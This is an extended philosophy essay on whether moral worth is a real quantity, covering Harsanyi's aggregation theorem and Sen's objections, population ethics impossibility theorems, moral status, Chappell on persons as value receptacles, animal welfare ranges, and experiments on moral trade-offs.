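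Some rankings can't be represented by real numbers. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, imagines someone entering heaven who may choose how good each of infinitely many days will be, by giving each day a whole number. Suppose one plan is better than another if it has the higher number on all but finitely many days. There is no best plan, and for any endless list of plans we can construct one that beats them all, by making day 1 better than it is in the first plan, day 2 better than it is in either of the first two, and so on. But in any collection of real numbers with no highest member, we can find an endless list such that no member of the collection is higher than every number on the list. So no assignment of real numbers can always give the better of two plans the higher number. Such a ranking can't obey all the axioms, so it doesn't contradict the theorem,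 but it shows that we can make sense of one plan being better than another without a number for how good each is.

### Harsanyi's theorem

By the 1950s, economists who followed Pareto had largely given up on Bentham's sum, because they doubted that anyone could measure one person's happiness and compare it with another's. Harsanyi revived it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He wrote about preferences, but philosophers often restate his theorem in terms of what is better for people. It then has three premises:

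1. For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms.
2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall obeys the axioms.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that we can represent the overall ranking by adding up everyone's utilities, after multiplying each person's by some positive number. Mill and Sidgwick both took this adding for granted, but Harsanyi derived it from premises that don't mention it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think his result may be the most important contribution to ethical theory of the last century.

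A pair of coin tosses shows where the addition comes from. Suppose Ann and Bob would each enjoy a concert, and neither minds whether the other goes. With the first coin, heads gives both of them a ticket and tails gives neither of them one. With the second coin, heads gives Ann the only ticket and tails gives it to Bob. Either way, each of them has an even chance of going. So the two tosses are equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob, and by the third premise they are equally good overall. By the second premise, the value of each toss is the average of the values of its two outcomes. If V stands for how good an outcome is overall, then

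½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(Ann only) + ½V(Bob only)

We can set V(neither) at 0, and then V(both) = V(Ann only) + V(Bob only). The good of giving tickets to both is the good of giving one only to Ann plus the good of giving one only to Bob.

Anyone who thinks equality matters in itself, and not just for its effects on each person, has a reason to reject the third premise. They may object that the tosses are not equally good, because the first always leaves Ann and Bob equal, while the second always leaves one of them disappointed.

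The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise in 1967. If there is only one ticket, giving it to Ann and giving it to Bob may be equally good, and the axioms then imply that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Ann. But the toss seems fairer. Harsanyi's defenders can answer that having had a fair chance is part of the outcome for Bob. This saves the premise, but we can then no longer describe an outcome just by who gets the ticket.

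The theorem also has a problem if people disagree about probabilities. Suppose Ann is sure that it will rain tomorrow and Bob is sure that it won't, so each is eager to bet against the other. If "good for" someone means what that person prefers, the third premise implies that the bet is an improvement, although they can't both be right about the odds. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990) proves, under strong assumptions, that the overall ranking can satisfy both Harsanyi's second and third premises only if everyone agrees about the probability of every event. The problem is less serious if the rankings concern what is really better for people, since we can then use the same probabilities for everyone.

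### What the sum adds up

Even if the premises are true, Amartya Sen argued, Harsanyi hadn't shown that we should add up people's welfare. Suppose welfare is a real quantity, w, and that each person's utility is the square root of w. This is consistent with all the premises. Now compare two outcomes for a society of two people:

| Welfare of the two people | Sum of utilities | Sum of welfare |
|---|---|---|
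| (100, 0) | 10 + 0 = 10 | 100 |
| (25, 25) | 5 + 5 = 10 | 50 |

The outcomes are equally good by Harsanyi's sum, but a classical utilitarian would prefer the first because it contains twice as much welfare. So the ranking in this example is *prioritarian* rather than utilitarian, even though it comes from adding up utilities. In a prioritarian ranking, a gain in welfare counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off.

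*The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes Sen's complaint that Harsanyi had no "independent concept of individual utilities" for social welfare to be the sum of. Harsanyi saw no problem, and replied that if we choose policies by adding up people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities but refuse to call those utilities welfare, we are engaged in a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". That would be a good reply if von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and welfare had to be the same. But if w is a real quantity, two outcomes in the table differ greatly in it, and someone who treats them as equally good has a substantive disagreement with Bentham.

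Harsanyi's theorem does, however, bear on how (100, 0) compares with (25, 25). If utility is the square root of welfare, an even chance of 100 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, and so does a certain 25, so the two are equally good for one person. For two people, it is then equally good if both have 25 or if one has 100 and the other has nothing. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, the theorem ties the right attitude to risk within a life to the right attitude to inequality between lives. If it is best to be cautious with one person's welfare, we must give priority to the worse off. If it is best to go by average welfare regardless of risk, we must be utilitarians.

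Fleurbaey and Mongin use a similar connection to answer Sen. They introduce the independent standard that he found missing, by imagining an observer who ranks certain outcomes by total welfare, as Bentham would. They then ask what happens if she also accepts Harsanyi's premises about risk. In Sen's example she contradicts herself:

1. She thinks that (100, 0) and (0, 100) are both better than (25, 25), because each has a larger total.
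2. So by the axioms she must think that tossing a coin between (100, 0) and (0, 100) is better than (25, 25).
3. But for each person the toss is an even chance of 100 or 0, which is exactly as good as 25 for certain.
4. So by Harsanyi's third premise the toss and (25, 25) are equally good.

Fleurbaey and Mongin prove, under some technical assumptions, that she can avoid such contradictions only if each person's utility is their welfare, apart from a change of unit and zero point. A utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's premises therefore can't accept Sen's square roots.

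This is a better answer than Harsanyi's own, but Sen could reply that it is only conditional. A utilitarian who thinks that welfare has its own scale, and that caution is often best for people, can reject the third premise instead. She would then sometimes choose a prospect that is worse for everyone, because its outcomes contain more total welfare. That is awkward, but she would not be confusing utility with welfare.

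### Letting risk fix the scale

Broome replies to Sen by questioning whether we already had a scale of welfare. In his example of the woman who thinks about philosophy, he stipulated that the goodness of her day was the number of hours she spent on it. That gave a scale without using gambles, but real lives don't come with one. Greaves writes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Broome accepts that we know what it is for one thing to be better than another, but doubts that we have a clear intuitive idea of how much better it is. If we lack one, we may use risk to supply it.

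Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with an analogy of Broome's. Suppose an even chance of a banana or a coconut is exactly as good for someone as an apple for certain. This is like finding that a banana and a coconut together weigh as much as two apples. We can then say that a banana is better than an apple by as much as an apple is better than a coconut. If we always measure differences in this way, a person's good and her utility have the same scale by definition. The square roots in Sen's example then can't arise, and Harsanyi's sum is a sum of people's good.

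Broome's reply assumes that nothing else has already fixed the scale. If we can measure amounts of pleasure without considering gambles, Sen can still ask why utility should match them. It also assumes that the ranking of prospects by how good they are for a person obeys all the axioms, including independence, which many people reject. And the reply gives each person a separate scale, without fixing how Ann's unit compares with Bob's.

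Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare different people's utilities by adding a principle of impartiality, which says that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Together with Harsanyi's premises, this principle lets us measure everyone's utility on one scale. But we can apply the principle only if we can already say when Ann and Bob are equally well off. Harsanyi's own theorem, as Greaves accepts, establishes at most that good is a weighted sum, in which some people's welfare might count for more than others'.

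Greaves develops Broome's idea into a defence of Harsanyi. She thinks the word "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory, and compares it to "big". People may agree about which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side, twice the face area or twice the volume, and a cube with twice the side has eight times the volume. The ordinary use of "big" doesn't settle which is meant. We can choose one of these meanings and still be talking about size, and Greaves thinks Harsanyi did the same for "well-being". On her view, Sen was wrong to demand proof that utility measures well-being, because there was no determinate quantity for utility to match.

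Greaves has to explain why we should choose a scale based on which risks are worth taking over other scales. Some hedonists would count the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice. Others might measure happiness by brain activity, such as how fast certain neurons fire. Greaves replies that neither method necessarily tracks how much a change matters, whereas the scale based on risks is at least related to importance.

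Another method, used by health economists, is to ask people to trade quality of life against time. Suppose two years with a bad back are as good for Maya as one year in good health. If a year that is neither good nor bad counts as 0 and a healthy year counts as 1, a year with a bad back counts as ½. But suppose that when we ask her about gambles, a year with a bad back is as good for her as an 80 per cent chance of a healthy year and a 20 per cent chance of a neutral one. It then counts as 0.8. Each method relies on an assumption. The first, for example, assumes that the good in a life is the sum of the good in its years. If such methods regularly gave the same result, we would have some reason to think they were measuring the same thing, as engineers do when different instruments give the same voltage. If the results differ and we pick one method, we are choosing a definition of how good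 a year is.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility to temperature, which people could at first only rank from colder to hotter and later learned to measure on a scale. The comparison helps Broome because it shows that a property can get its scale long after people learn to rank things by it. But the absolute scale of temperature is more than a convenient choice, because it appears in the gas law and many other laws of physics. A similar case for utility would need laws that connect it to more than choices between gambles.

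In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) granted that Broome and Mathias Risse had pointed to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still rejected their proposal. Broome's and Greaves's defence also creates a problem for anyone who believes that worth is a real quantity. If welfare already had its own scale, they still have to answer Sen's question. If welfare gets its scale from gambles, they can answer Sen, but then Harsanyi's theorem is no evidence that welfare came in amounts before we chose how to measure it. Some lives may still really be better than others, just as some boxes really are bigger than others.

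### Which comes first

Someone who thinks worth is a real quantity would naturally say Maya should prefer the better prospect because it has more expected value. According to Easwaran, people thought of expected utility this way from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth, and they often still apply it this way. But the orthodox view in decision theory, which he associates with Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey, is that preferences come first and utilities are only mathematical constructions from them.

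The difference matters when we give advice. Suppose we tell Maya to give up the sea for an 80 per cent chance of Iceland and a 20 per cent chance of home, because the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 and the sea has only 0.7. On the orthodox view, 0.7 just records that she would accept the gamble. If she refuses, either we gave the sea the wrong number or her preferences don't obey the axioms and she has no utility function. She hasn't failed to maximise her utility in either case, so the number can't be her reason for accepting the gamble.

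Some philosophers have tried to justify expected utility by appealing to the long run. Over enough similar gambles, a person's average result will almost certainly be close to the expected value. Easwaran notes that this doesn't help with a choice she will make only once, such as whether to emigrate. Even with many gambles, she can be only nearly certain of doing well, and she needs a principle for deciding how much to risk for that near certainty.

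Easwaran therefore starts from probabilities and utilities and works out what a person ought to prefer. He begins with a few cases where one act clearly offers more than another, then identifies pairs of acts that she ought to be indifferent between. If she ought to prefer A to B, and ought to be indifferent between B and C, then she ought to prefer A to C. By repeating this step, he recovers all the preferences that the usual theory requires, and he proves that the requirements never conflict. He shows that someone who thinks value comes first can build a complete alternative to the orthodox view, though he doesn't claim to have refuted that view.

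This suits a realist about worth, who can then say that value justifies preferences. But Easwaran takes the utilities as given, so he doesn't show that anything has them. A realist who wants to use his method still has to say what the amounts are and how we know them, which is close to what Sen wanted from Harsanyi.

She could also agree with Broome that amounts of good come from facts about which prospects are better, without agreeing that those facts come from anyone's preferences. A child with a fever may prefer to refuse the medicine, though taking it is better for her. On this view, the comparison is real and doesn't depend on what the child wants, and we use numbers to describe many such comparisons at once.

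### A ranking that nobody can have

Harsanyi's theorem compares only outcomes that contain the same people. Many decisions also affect who will exist, and here some theorems seem to show that we can't rank outcomes acceptably at all. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several of them. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, describes one with four conditions, each of which seems hard to deny:

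1. Quality: there is some population, in which everyone has the same very high welfare, that is at least as good as any population whose members all have very low positive welfare.
2. Inequality aversion: if we add enough badly off people to a well-off population, the result is no better than a population of the same total size in which everyone has the same welfare, at some level between the two.
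3. Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the second, then the first is better.
4. Dominance addition: if we make everyone in a population better off and also add people whose lives are worth living, we don't make things worse.

No ranking can meet all four conditions. Suppose the excellent population required by the quality condition is A, a million people with welfare 100. If we raise everyone in A to 101 and add a billion people with welfare 1, the result is at least as good as A, by dominance addition. Suppose a billion people is enough for inequality aversion to apply. Then it would be at least as good for all 1,001 million people to have welfare 2, and better still, by egalitarian dominance, for them all to have welfare 3. So the population at welfare 3 is better than A. But 3 is very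 low, so by the quality condition A is at least as good as that population, which is a contradiction.

The theorem allows consistent rankings of populations, such as by total or average welfare. Ranking by total welfare puts the population at level 3, which has a total of about 3,000 million, above A, which has 100 million, so it violates only the quality condition. Ranking by average welfare violates dominance addition, because the billion extra people bring the average down from 100 to about 1.1. Each of these rankings requires us to give up something that seemed obvious.

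This inconsistency may count against the intuitions more than against the ranking. Followers of Aristotle believed that heavier things fall faster. Galileo pointed out that a light stone tied to a heavy one should then slow it down, but that the two together should also fall faster than either alone, because they are heavier. People gave up the belief about heavy things rather than concluding that stones have no speed. Similarly, if four of our beliefs about populations can't all be true, at least one of them is false, whether or not worth is real.

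It is reasonable to doubt the quality condition. When we picture a billion lives barely worth living, we probably imagine one drab life and respond to that, without adjusting for the number of lives. Eckersley cites the philosopher Michael Huemer, who accepts what philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population of such lives could be better than a smaller and much happier one.

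Ranking populations by their average welfare avoids that conclusion but leads to a worse one. Take a thousand people with welfare 100. If we add another thousand with welfare 90, the average falls to 95. If we instead add one tormented person with welfare −100, it falls only to about 99.8. By this standard, adding the tormented person is better than adding a thousand happy people. Arrhenius called this the Sadistic Conclusion. Another of his theorems shows that every complete ranking of populations has at least one of six unwelcome results, including this one.

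The comparison with Galileo is imperfect, because physicists could also test their ideas by dropping stones. We can't test the worth of a population that way, so when we give up one of the conditions, we have to rely on others that might be equally mistaken. Eckersley doubts that we know enough to choose which one to reject. He would rather leave some populations unranked, at least in computer systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, and he proves that this requires leaving at least two of the comparisons in the argument unsettled.

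Someone who agrees with Geach that outcomes are never simply good or bad can reject all four conditions, since all four are claims that one population is better than another or at least as good. But egalitarian dominance is hard to reject. If the same people will exist in two possible futures, and each of them would be better off in the first, most of us think that the first would be better, and we can think so without knowing what a population is for.

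## Whether the worth of persons and animals is a property that explains duties

Even if Geach was right that no outcome is simply good, people might still have moral worth. A nurse who turns a patient in bed may think she owes him this, whether or not it makes the world better. If someone asks her why, she can say that he has moral worth. She can also say that he would otherwise get painful bedsores and have every right to complain. It isn't obvious what the first answer adds to the second.

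### Status and the features behind it

In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum break the claim that a being has moral status into three parts: the being has interests, people have obligations about how they treat it, and its interests are the basis of those obligations. They accept that we could say all this without the word "status".

James Rachels thought we would do better without the idea of moral worth. In *Drawing Lines* (2004) he denied that any characteristic separates the creatures that deserve respect from those that don't. Sencerz, in *Toward a Moderate Hierarchical View About the Moral Status of Animals*, quotes Rachels's alternative, "an array of characteristics and an array of treatments", in which each characteristic justifies some kinds of treatment and not others. For example, a dog and its owner can both feel pain, which is a reason not to kick either of them. The owner,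 unlike the dog, also has secrets and cares who knows them, so reading her diary wrongs her. Once we know what each of them can feel and care about, saying that one has a higher status doesn't help explain our duties to them.

Benjamin Sachs reached a similar conclusion in *The Status of Moral Status* (2011). He argues that whether people use "status" to sum up a being's other features, to state a further fact about it, or to express an attitude towards it, they could say what they mean more clearly in other words.

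A realist about worth will be most interested in the further fact. Hardly anyone believes that two dogs could be exactly alike in every other way while only one had moral status. That doesn't mean status explains nothing, since two boxes of gas with the same molecular motion can't differ in temperature either. But temperature is useful because very different things at the same temperature share something important, since no heat flows between them when they touch. Rachels denied that beings with moral status share anything comparable. If he was right, status explains much less than temperature does.

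Horta (2017), in *Why the Concept of Moral Status Should be Abandoned*, thinks the concept does harm. If it only means that a being's interests count, he finds it trivial and confusing. If it means that one being's interests count for more than another's equally strong interests, he thinks it has implausible results. Suppose a woman has a higher status than a dog because her ability to reason is so valuable. Then it seems we should put her use of that ability before her well-being, and bring her a hard crossword before we treat her toothache. There could also be a being with such superior abilities that its interests outweigh everyone else's put together, which Horta calls a status monster.

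These are good objections to ranking beings by how clever they are. They are weaker against people who use "status" only to say whose interests count, because a trivial concept can still be convenient.

### Who can be wronged

DeGrazia and Millum keep the concept, partly for convenience and partly because it captures the idea that a being matters in itself. They distinguish doing wrong from wronging someone. A vandal who wrecks a car wrongs its owner, not the car. But someone might beat a wild bird to death for no reason, when the bird belongs to nobody and nobody will ever find out. DeGrazia and Millum think we can explain why this is wrong only by saying that it wrongs the bird.

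Rachels could reply that the bird's pain is explanation enough. Sencerz thinks this is for practical purposes the same as saying that the bird has moral standing. But a reason to prevent pain seems somewhat different from a duty to the one who feels it. Debts are similar. If Bob has borrowed £50 from Ann, she is his creditor. He owes her the money because she lent it to him, and calling her his creditor doesn't explain the debt, since being a creditor just is being owed money. But it is useful to know who the creditor is, because she, unlike a bystander, can forgive the debt. In the same way, a patient can release his nurse from a promise, and she should apologise to him if she breaks it.

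In an online comment, the philosopher Delon holds that moral status consists in the treatment that moral agents owe to whoever has it. If so, having moral status is like being a creditor, in that it identifies whom we owe but can't explain why we owe them anything. To explain that, we have to look at what the being can feel, want and plan. Rachels was therefore right about the explanation, but a list of characteristics does not by itself show to whom we owe our duties.

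### Equal standing and unequal ability

Most people think that adults have equal moral status, although adults differ in almost every ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jeff McMahan's view that this implies that when killing someone is wrong, the victim's age, intelligence, temperament or social circumstances don't make it more or less wrong. On this account, murdering an eighty-year-old is as wrong as murdering a twenty-year-old, even though the twenty-year-old would lose many more years. Anyone who derives our duties directly from people's features has to explain this equality. Intelligence comes in degrees, so if it gives people a right to life, we would expect more intelligent people to have a stronger one.

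One answer is that a being needs only a certain minimum of the relevant ability to have full status, and having more makes no difference. The political philosopher John Rawls compared this to being inside a circle, where a point near the edge is just as much inside as the centre is. But according to the encyclopedia, a threshold can seem arbitrary. If the ability to value things gives a being full status, then a being that can occasionally just about recognise one value has the same status as the rest of us, while a being that falls just short of the threshold may have far less.

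But we can have a threshold without the concept of status. A patient may refuse an operation if she understands well enough what it involves. A surgeon who becomes a patient understands it much better, but she has no stronger right to refuse. In both cases the right comes directly from the understanding. Someone who says that everyone has equal worth still has to explain why worth doesn't increase with the abilities that give rise to it.

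Human beings whose mental abilities are no greater than an animal's present a harder problem. Rachels believed that how we may treat an individual depends on its own characteristics, not on the groups it belongs to. He concluded that we are mistaken to treat the life of an infant with Tay-Sachs disease, whose mind will never develop, with more respect than that of an intelligent chimpanzee. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, largely agrees, and jokes that his conclusions and Rachels's are "abhorrent to all right-thinking people". However, he thinks that special relations, such as being someone's parent, also give us duties.

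Their opponents say that the infant has full status because she belongs to a kind whose normal members can reason. McMahan asks us to suppose that all human beings are born sinful and deserve hell unless Jesus saves them, except for one woman whom God made without sin. If she deserved whatever is appropriate to a normal member of her kind, she would deserve hell too, which hardly anyone would accept. Someone might reply that belonging to a kind can raise an individual's standing but never lower it, though they would then have to explain why.

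### Price and dignity

Kant thought that people have a different kind of worth from things. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that an equivalent can replace whatever has a price, whereas what is above all price and has no equivalent has dignity. A removal firm that breaks a woman's kettle can buy her another, but if its van kills her brother, no replacement can make up for his death.

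According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant thought that rational beings have dignity because they can set ends for themselves by reasoning. *Animals and Ethics*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that animals have desires but, on Kant's view, can't stand back from them and choose what to do, so their interests don't count directly. Kant opposed cruelty to animals because it might make people cruel to each other. That seems the wrong explanation of why beating the bird is bad, since the beating would be wrong even if the man was always kind to people afterwards.

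Tom Regan wanted to extend something like Kant's dignity to many animals. He held that every conscious subject of a life has equal inherent value. Rowlands explains in *Animal Rights* that Regan regarded this value as an objective property, which a being has whether or not anyone values it. Critics can ask why he didn't derive rights directly from being the subject of a life, without appealing to inherent value.

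Regan introduced inherent value as an alternative to utilitarianism, which he thought treats people and animals as only containers. He compared them to cups of sweet or bitter liquid, and said that for a utilitarian only the liquid has value. Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, described one version of the theory as if it didn't matter when a container breaks, provided that its contents can be poured into another without spilling.

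### Two lives and two tens

Chappell's *Value Receptacles* answers the objection that utilitarians treat people as containers for value. Part of the answer is that utilitarians can say pleasure is good because it is good for the person who feels it. Suppose two utilitarians want to relieve Bob's agony, and both then become convinced that this pain is somehow good for him. One of them wanted to help Bob, so she no longer has that reason to stop the pain. The other, who wanted there to be less pain in the world, still has her reason, and only she treats Bob as a container.

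Chappell thinks there is a deeper worry. He imagines a consequentialist called Connie, who finds two people dying of poison and has only enough antivenom for one. Saving either would add the same amount to total welfare. She sees their pleading faces and feels completely indifferent, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that she is making a deep moral mistake.

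Connie is right that neither life is worth more than the other, but she mistakenly treats both people as means to something else. We don't care which banknotes we have because we only want what they will buy. Similarly, Connie's one ultimate desire is for as much total welfare as possible, and saving either person would satisfy it equally well.

Chappell argues that a utilitarian can value each person's welfare separately, for its own sake. Let w₁ be Ann's welfare, w₂ Bob's, and so on. Connie values only the total,

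W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

and cares about Ann's welfare only as a part of it. On the view that Chappell calls token-pluralistic utilitarianism, w₁, w₂ and the rest are distinct final values, which means that each is worth wanting for its own sake. They are all the same type of good and they have equal weight, but Ann's welfare is one instance of it and Bob's is another. We can still add them up to compare outcomes, as in Harsanyi's sum, but the total isn't what we ultimately care about.

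Chappell explains the difference with works of art. If there are two equally effective ways to save a painting from a fire, we should be indifferent between them. If we can save either the painting or an equally great sculpture, we should feel torn, because we will lose something irreplaceable whichever we choose. Within a single life, some pleasures are interchangeable, and Chappell doesn't mind whether he gets a massage on his left foot or his right. Similarly, someone who invests $5 and gets back $10 has nothing to regret. But Connie should feel torn between the two people, and should regret the death of the one she doesn't save, for that person's sake.

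Chappell considers the objection that a utilitarian can't have a separate desire for the welfare of a stranger she has never heard of. He replies that she can care about strangers in general, in place of the separate concern she would have for each if she knew them. People who might never exist are a harder case, since there may never be anyone for her to care about. He suggests that she could still want each possible life separately, for the sake of the world, and that if this fails, other moral theories will have the same problem.

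This is a good reply to the charge that utilitarians must treat people like money. It also separates two ideas in Kant's account of dignity. When we say that a person has no equivalent, we may mean that nobody can replace her, or that nothing can outweigh her. Chappell's utilitarian can accept that she is irreplaceable and still hold that other things can outweigh her.

But she will still do everything Connie would do. The doctor in Transplant must kill her patient, though she should regret it for his sake. Chappell recognises that people may still object to what utilitarians tell us to do, and defends only the attitude behind it.

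*The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) discusses another example, from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. We can save him from an hour of severe pain only by interrupting a football match that very many people are enjoying. Most of us think we should help Jones, however many people are watching. But even if each viewer's pleasure is a separate value, enough of these pleasures will outweigh his pain.

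Derek Parfit argued for adding up even very small benefits. Suppose we would always rather give one person an extra year of life than give any number of others an extra minute each. Imagine a community of just over a million people, in which we make this choice once for each person. Everyone gains a year. If we had chosen the minutes every time, everyone would have gained over a million minutes, or about two years.

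So we can't always ignore small benefits. But each member of Parfit's community stands to lose a whole year, while Scanlon's viewers lose only part of a football match. Chappell and Meissner answer that the value of one choice doesn't depend on how often we repeat it, so it must be better to give the minutes even once. That follows if we should simply produce the most value, but the example of Jones makes people doubt that we should.

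Chappell's argument also challenges the view that ethics could consist of a utility function. Connie and a utilitarian who values people separately assign the same number to every outcome. If Connie is making a deep moral mistake and the other utilitarian isn't, then their shared utility function leaves out something that matters morally.

### Numbers for animals

A utilitarian who counts animals' welfare has to decide how much each animal can contribute to the total. In January 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published estimates of the welfare ranges of eleven farmed species, as part of the project behind *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024), a book edited by the philosopher Bob Fischer. A species' welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst that one of its members can feel at a given time. The researchers set the human range at 1.

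Nobody can measure a chicken's welfare range directly. The researchers searched the scientific literature for about ninety traits that might be evidence of it, such as play and behaviour that resembles anxiety. They used several models to turn this evidence into numbers, ran simulations to allow for their uncertainty, and adjusted the results for the chance that a species feels nothing.

Their median estimate for chickens was 0.332, with a 90 per cent range from 0.002 to 0.869. For pigs it was 0.515, with a range from 0.005 to 1.031. If the median for chickens is right, an hour of the worst pain three chickens can feel is about as bad as an hour of the worst pain one person can feel. It would take 500 chickens at the bottom of the range and fewer than two at the top.

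These figures are estimates of how much chickens can feel, and they don't show that a chicken has a third of a person's worth. They rest on assumptions that the researchers stated, including hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse. If friendship and knowledge also make a life go better, the gap between people and chickens may be larger.

They also assumed that equal amounts of welfare matter equally, whoever has them. No study of chickens could confirm this assumption, and without it the welfare range is not a moral weight. Sencerz defends Donald VanDeVeer's conflicting view that when a person and an animal have similar interests at stake, we may favour the one with much greater psychological capacities. Someone who agrees might want to reduce the chicken's 0.332 further because of its lower status. But she would need to avoid counting the chicken's simpler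 mind twice, since it may already have lowered the welfare range.

Even tiny weights can add up to a large total. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) consider the principle that we owe a being concern in proportion to its capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain. They combine it with the guess that many insects have at least a millionth of the average person's capacity. If that held for all of the roughly 10¹⁹ insects, together they would count for as much as 10¹³ people, over a thousand times the number alive today. Insect welfare might then be our highest priority. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong leave open whether we should accept this conclusion or reject the principle.

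We could also reject the idea that welfare is all we need to know about. DeGrazia and Millum count similar interests equally, including a chicken's, but they think that some beings also have rights against being sacrificed for the greater good. They give the strongest rights to beings who understand their lives as a kind of story. On this view, even if two beings had the same welfare range, it could be permissible to sacrifice one to prevent greater suffering but wrong to sacrifice the other.

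## What experiments and surveys show about moral judgement

Most people can judge, without consulting a theory, whether it is permissible to sacrifice some beings for the good of others. If they do this by comparing amounts of one thing, their answers to different questions should be consistent. Psychologists have tested whether these answers are consistent.

### Compromises in a war dilemma

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 American adults to imagine a war that country A is certain to win. If A bombs the enemy's civilians, the enemy will surrender sooner, and fewer soldiers will die on both sides. Each person answered 21 versions with different numbers, and said which of the available outcomes felt morally right. Here are two of the versions, with the options written as (millions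 of civilians spared, millions of soldiers saved):

- Version 1: (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4) or (0, 6)
- Version 2: (2, 0), (1, 3) or (0, 7)

The researchers checked the answers against the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which economists use to test whether a shopper's purchases are consistent. A person violates the axiom if some of her choices show, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that she ranks x at least as high as y, while others show that she ranks y above x.

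Two choices are enough to show that someone's ranking of the outcomes is inconsistent. Suppose Clara picks (0, 6) over (1, 4) in version 1. Since (1, 4) is better than (1, 3), because it saves a million more soldiers, she ranks (0, 6) above (1, 3). In version 2 she picks (1, 3) over (0, 7). Since (0, 7) is better than (0, 6), she also ranks (1, 3) above (0, 6), which contradicts her first ranking.

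Anyone who always picks the option with the highest value on some sensible utility function will satisfy the axiom. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967 for a finite list of choices from budgets like a shopper's. If the choices satisfy the axiom, there is a utility function that gives each chosen option at least as high a number as anything else the person could have chosen. Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Afriat's doesn't need any gambles, but its numbers represent only how the person ranks the options.

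Satisfying the axiom 21 times in a row is difficult. Respondents could violate it up to 152 times, and simulated respondents who answered at random had a median of 61 violations. But when the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts, 71 per cent of the real respondents had none. Some of them avoided violations by giving the same extreme answer every time, such as sparing all the civilians. Most people, however, compromised at least once, and 59 per cent of those who did so in this part of the experiment had no violations.

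The result bears on a dispute about how people make moral judgements. The psychologist Joshua Greene holds that a quick emotional process usually makes us unwilling to harm anyone, while slower reasoning leads us to count the lives at stake. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of this dual-process theory, calls it perhaps the most influential theory to come out of research on such dilemmas. Greene and Fiery Cushman had suggested that the emotional process produces an absolute demand, which people can't weigh against anything else. If that were right, people would not choose to kill some of the civilians to save some of the soldiers.

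Greene answered that his dual-process theory doesn't rule out compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) said this missed their main point, that people's compromises were consistent with each other. They think the mind has a system that weighs the competing values and picks the best available option, and that Greene's theory includes no such system.

Guzmán and colleagues also worked out a utility function that fits the average answers. If c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved, both in millions, then with a little rounding it is

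V = √(0.61c) + √(0.39s)

For version 1 this gives 1.35 for (3, 0), 1.99 for (2, 2), 2.03 for (1, 4) and 1.53 for (0, 6), so the best option is to spare one million civilians and save four million soldiers. Compromises score higher because, with square roots, each further million of either group adds less than the last.

Every respondent also answered the 21 versions a second time with one fact changed. Some were told that the soldiers had volunteered. The weights in the formula then moved to about 0.80 for civilians and 0.20 for soldiers, and the best option in version 1 became (2, 2). Others were told that the civilians had supported the war, and civilians and soldiers then counted about equally.

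### What a utility function leaves open

These findings are good evidence that people can make moral trade-offs consistently, but much weaker evidence that people detect how much worth each outcome has. The respondents who spared all the civilians every time satisfied the axiom perfectly, and V = c describes their choices. But they may simply have thought that armies must not kill civilians, without comparing amounts of anything.

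Splitting the difference could also produce compromises that satisfy the axiom, although Guzmán and colleagues write that no inflexible rule can. If every version had an exact halfway option, and someone always spared half the civilians and saved half the soldiers, her choices would maximise c × s. In version 1, halfway is (1.5, 3), which gives 4.5, and no other point between the two extremes gives more. Her choices would fit a utility function even if she had never considered how much a life is worth. The average answers didn't follow this rule, since people saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But the example shows that we can't infer from consistent choices that someone weighed one thing against another.

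People's utility functions also differed. If people were perceiving the worth of the outcomes, a person who always spared the civilians and another who always saved the soldiers could not both have perceived it correctly. Their answers are what we would expect if each were expressing her own priorities. A realist can reply that some people weigh lives badly, just as some people judge distances badly. But we can check a distance with a tape measure, and we have no comparable way to check the worth of an outcome.

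The change in the weights does not count against realism, though. A realist can hold that a volunteer's death is less bad than a conscript's, because the volunteer accepted the risk. The respondents would then be reacting to a real difference between the outcomes. Guzmán and colleagues think the mind builds a new function for each situation, but this psychological claim leaves open whether any of these functions is correct.

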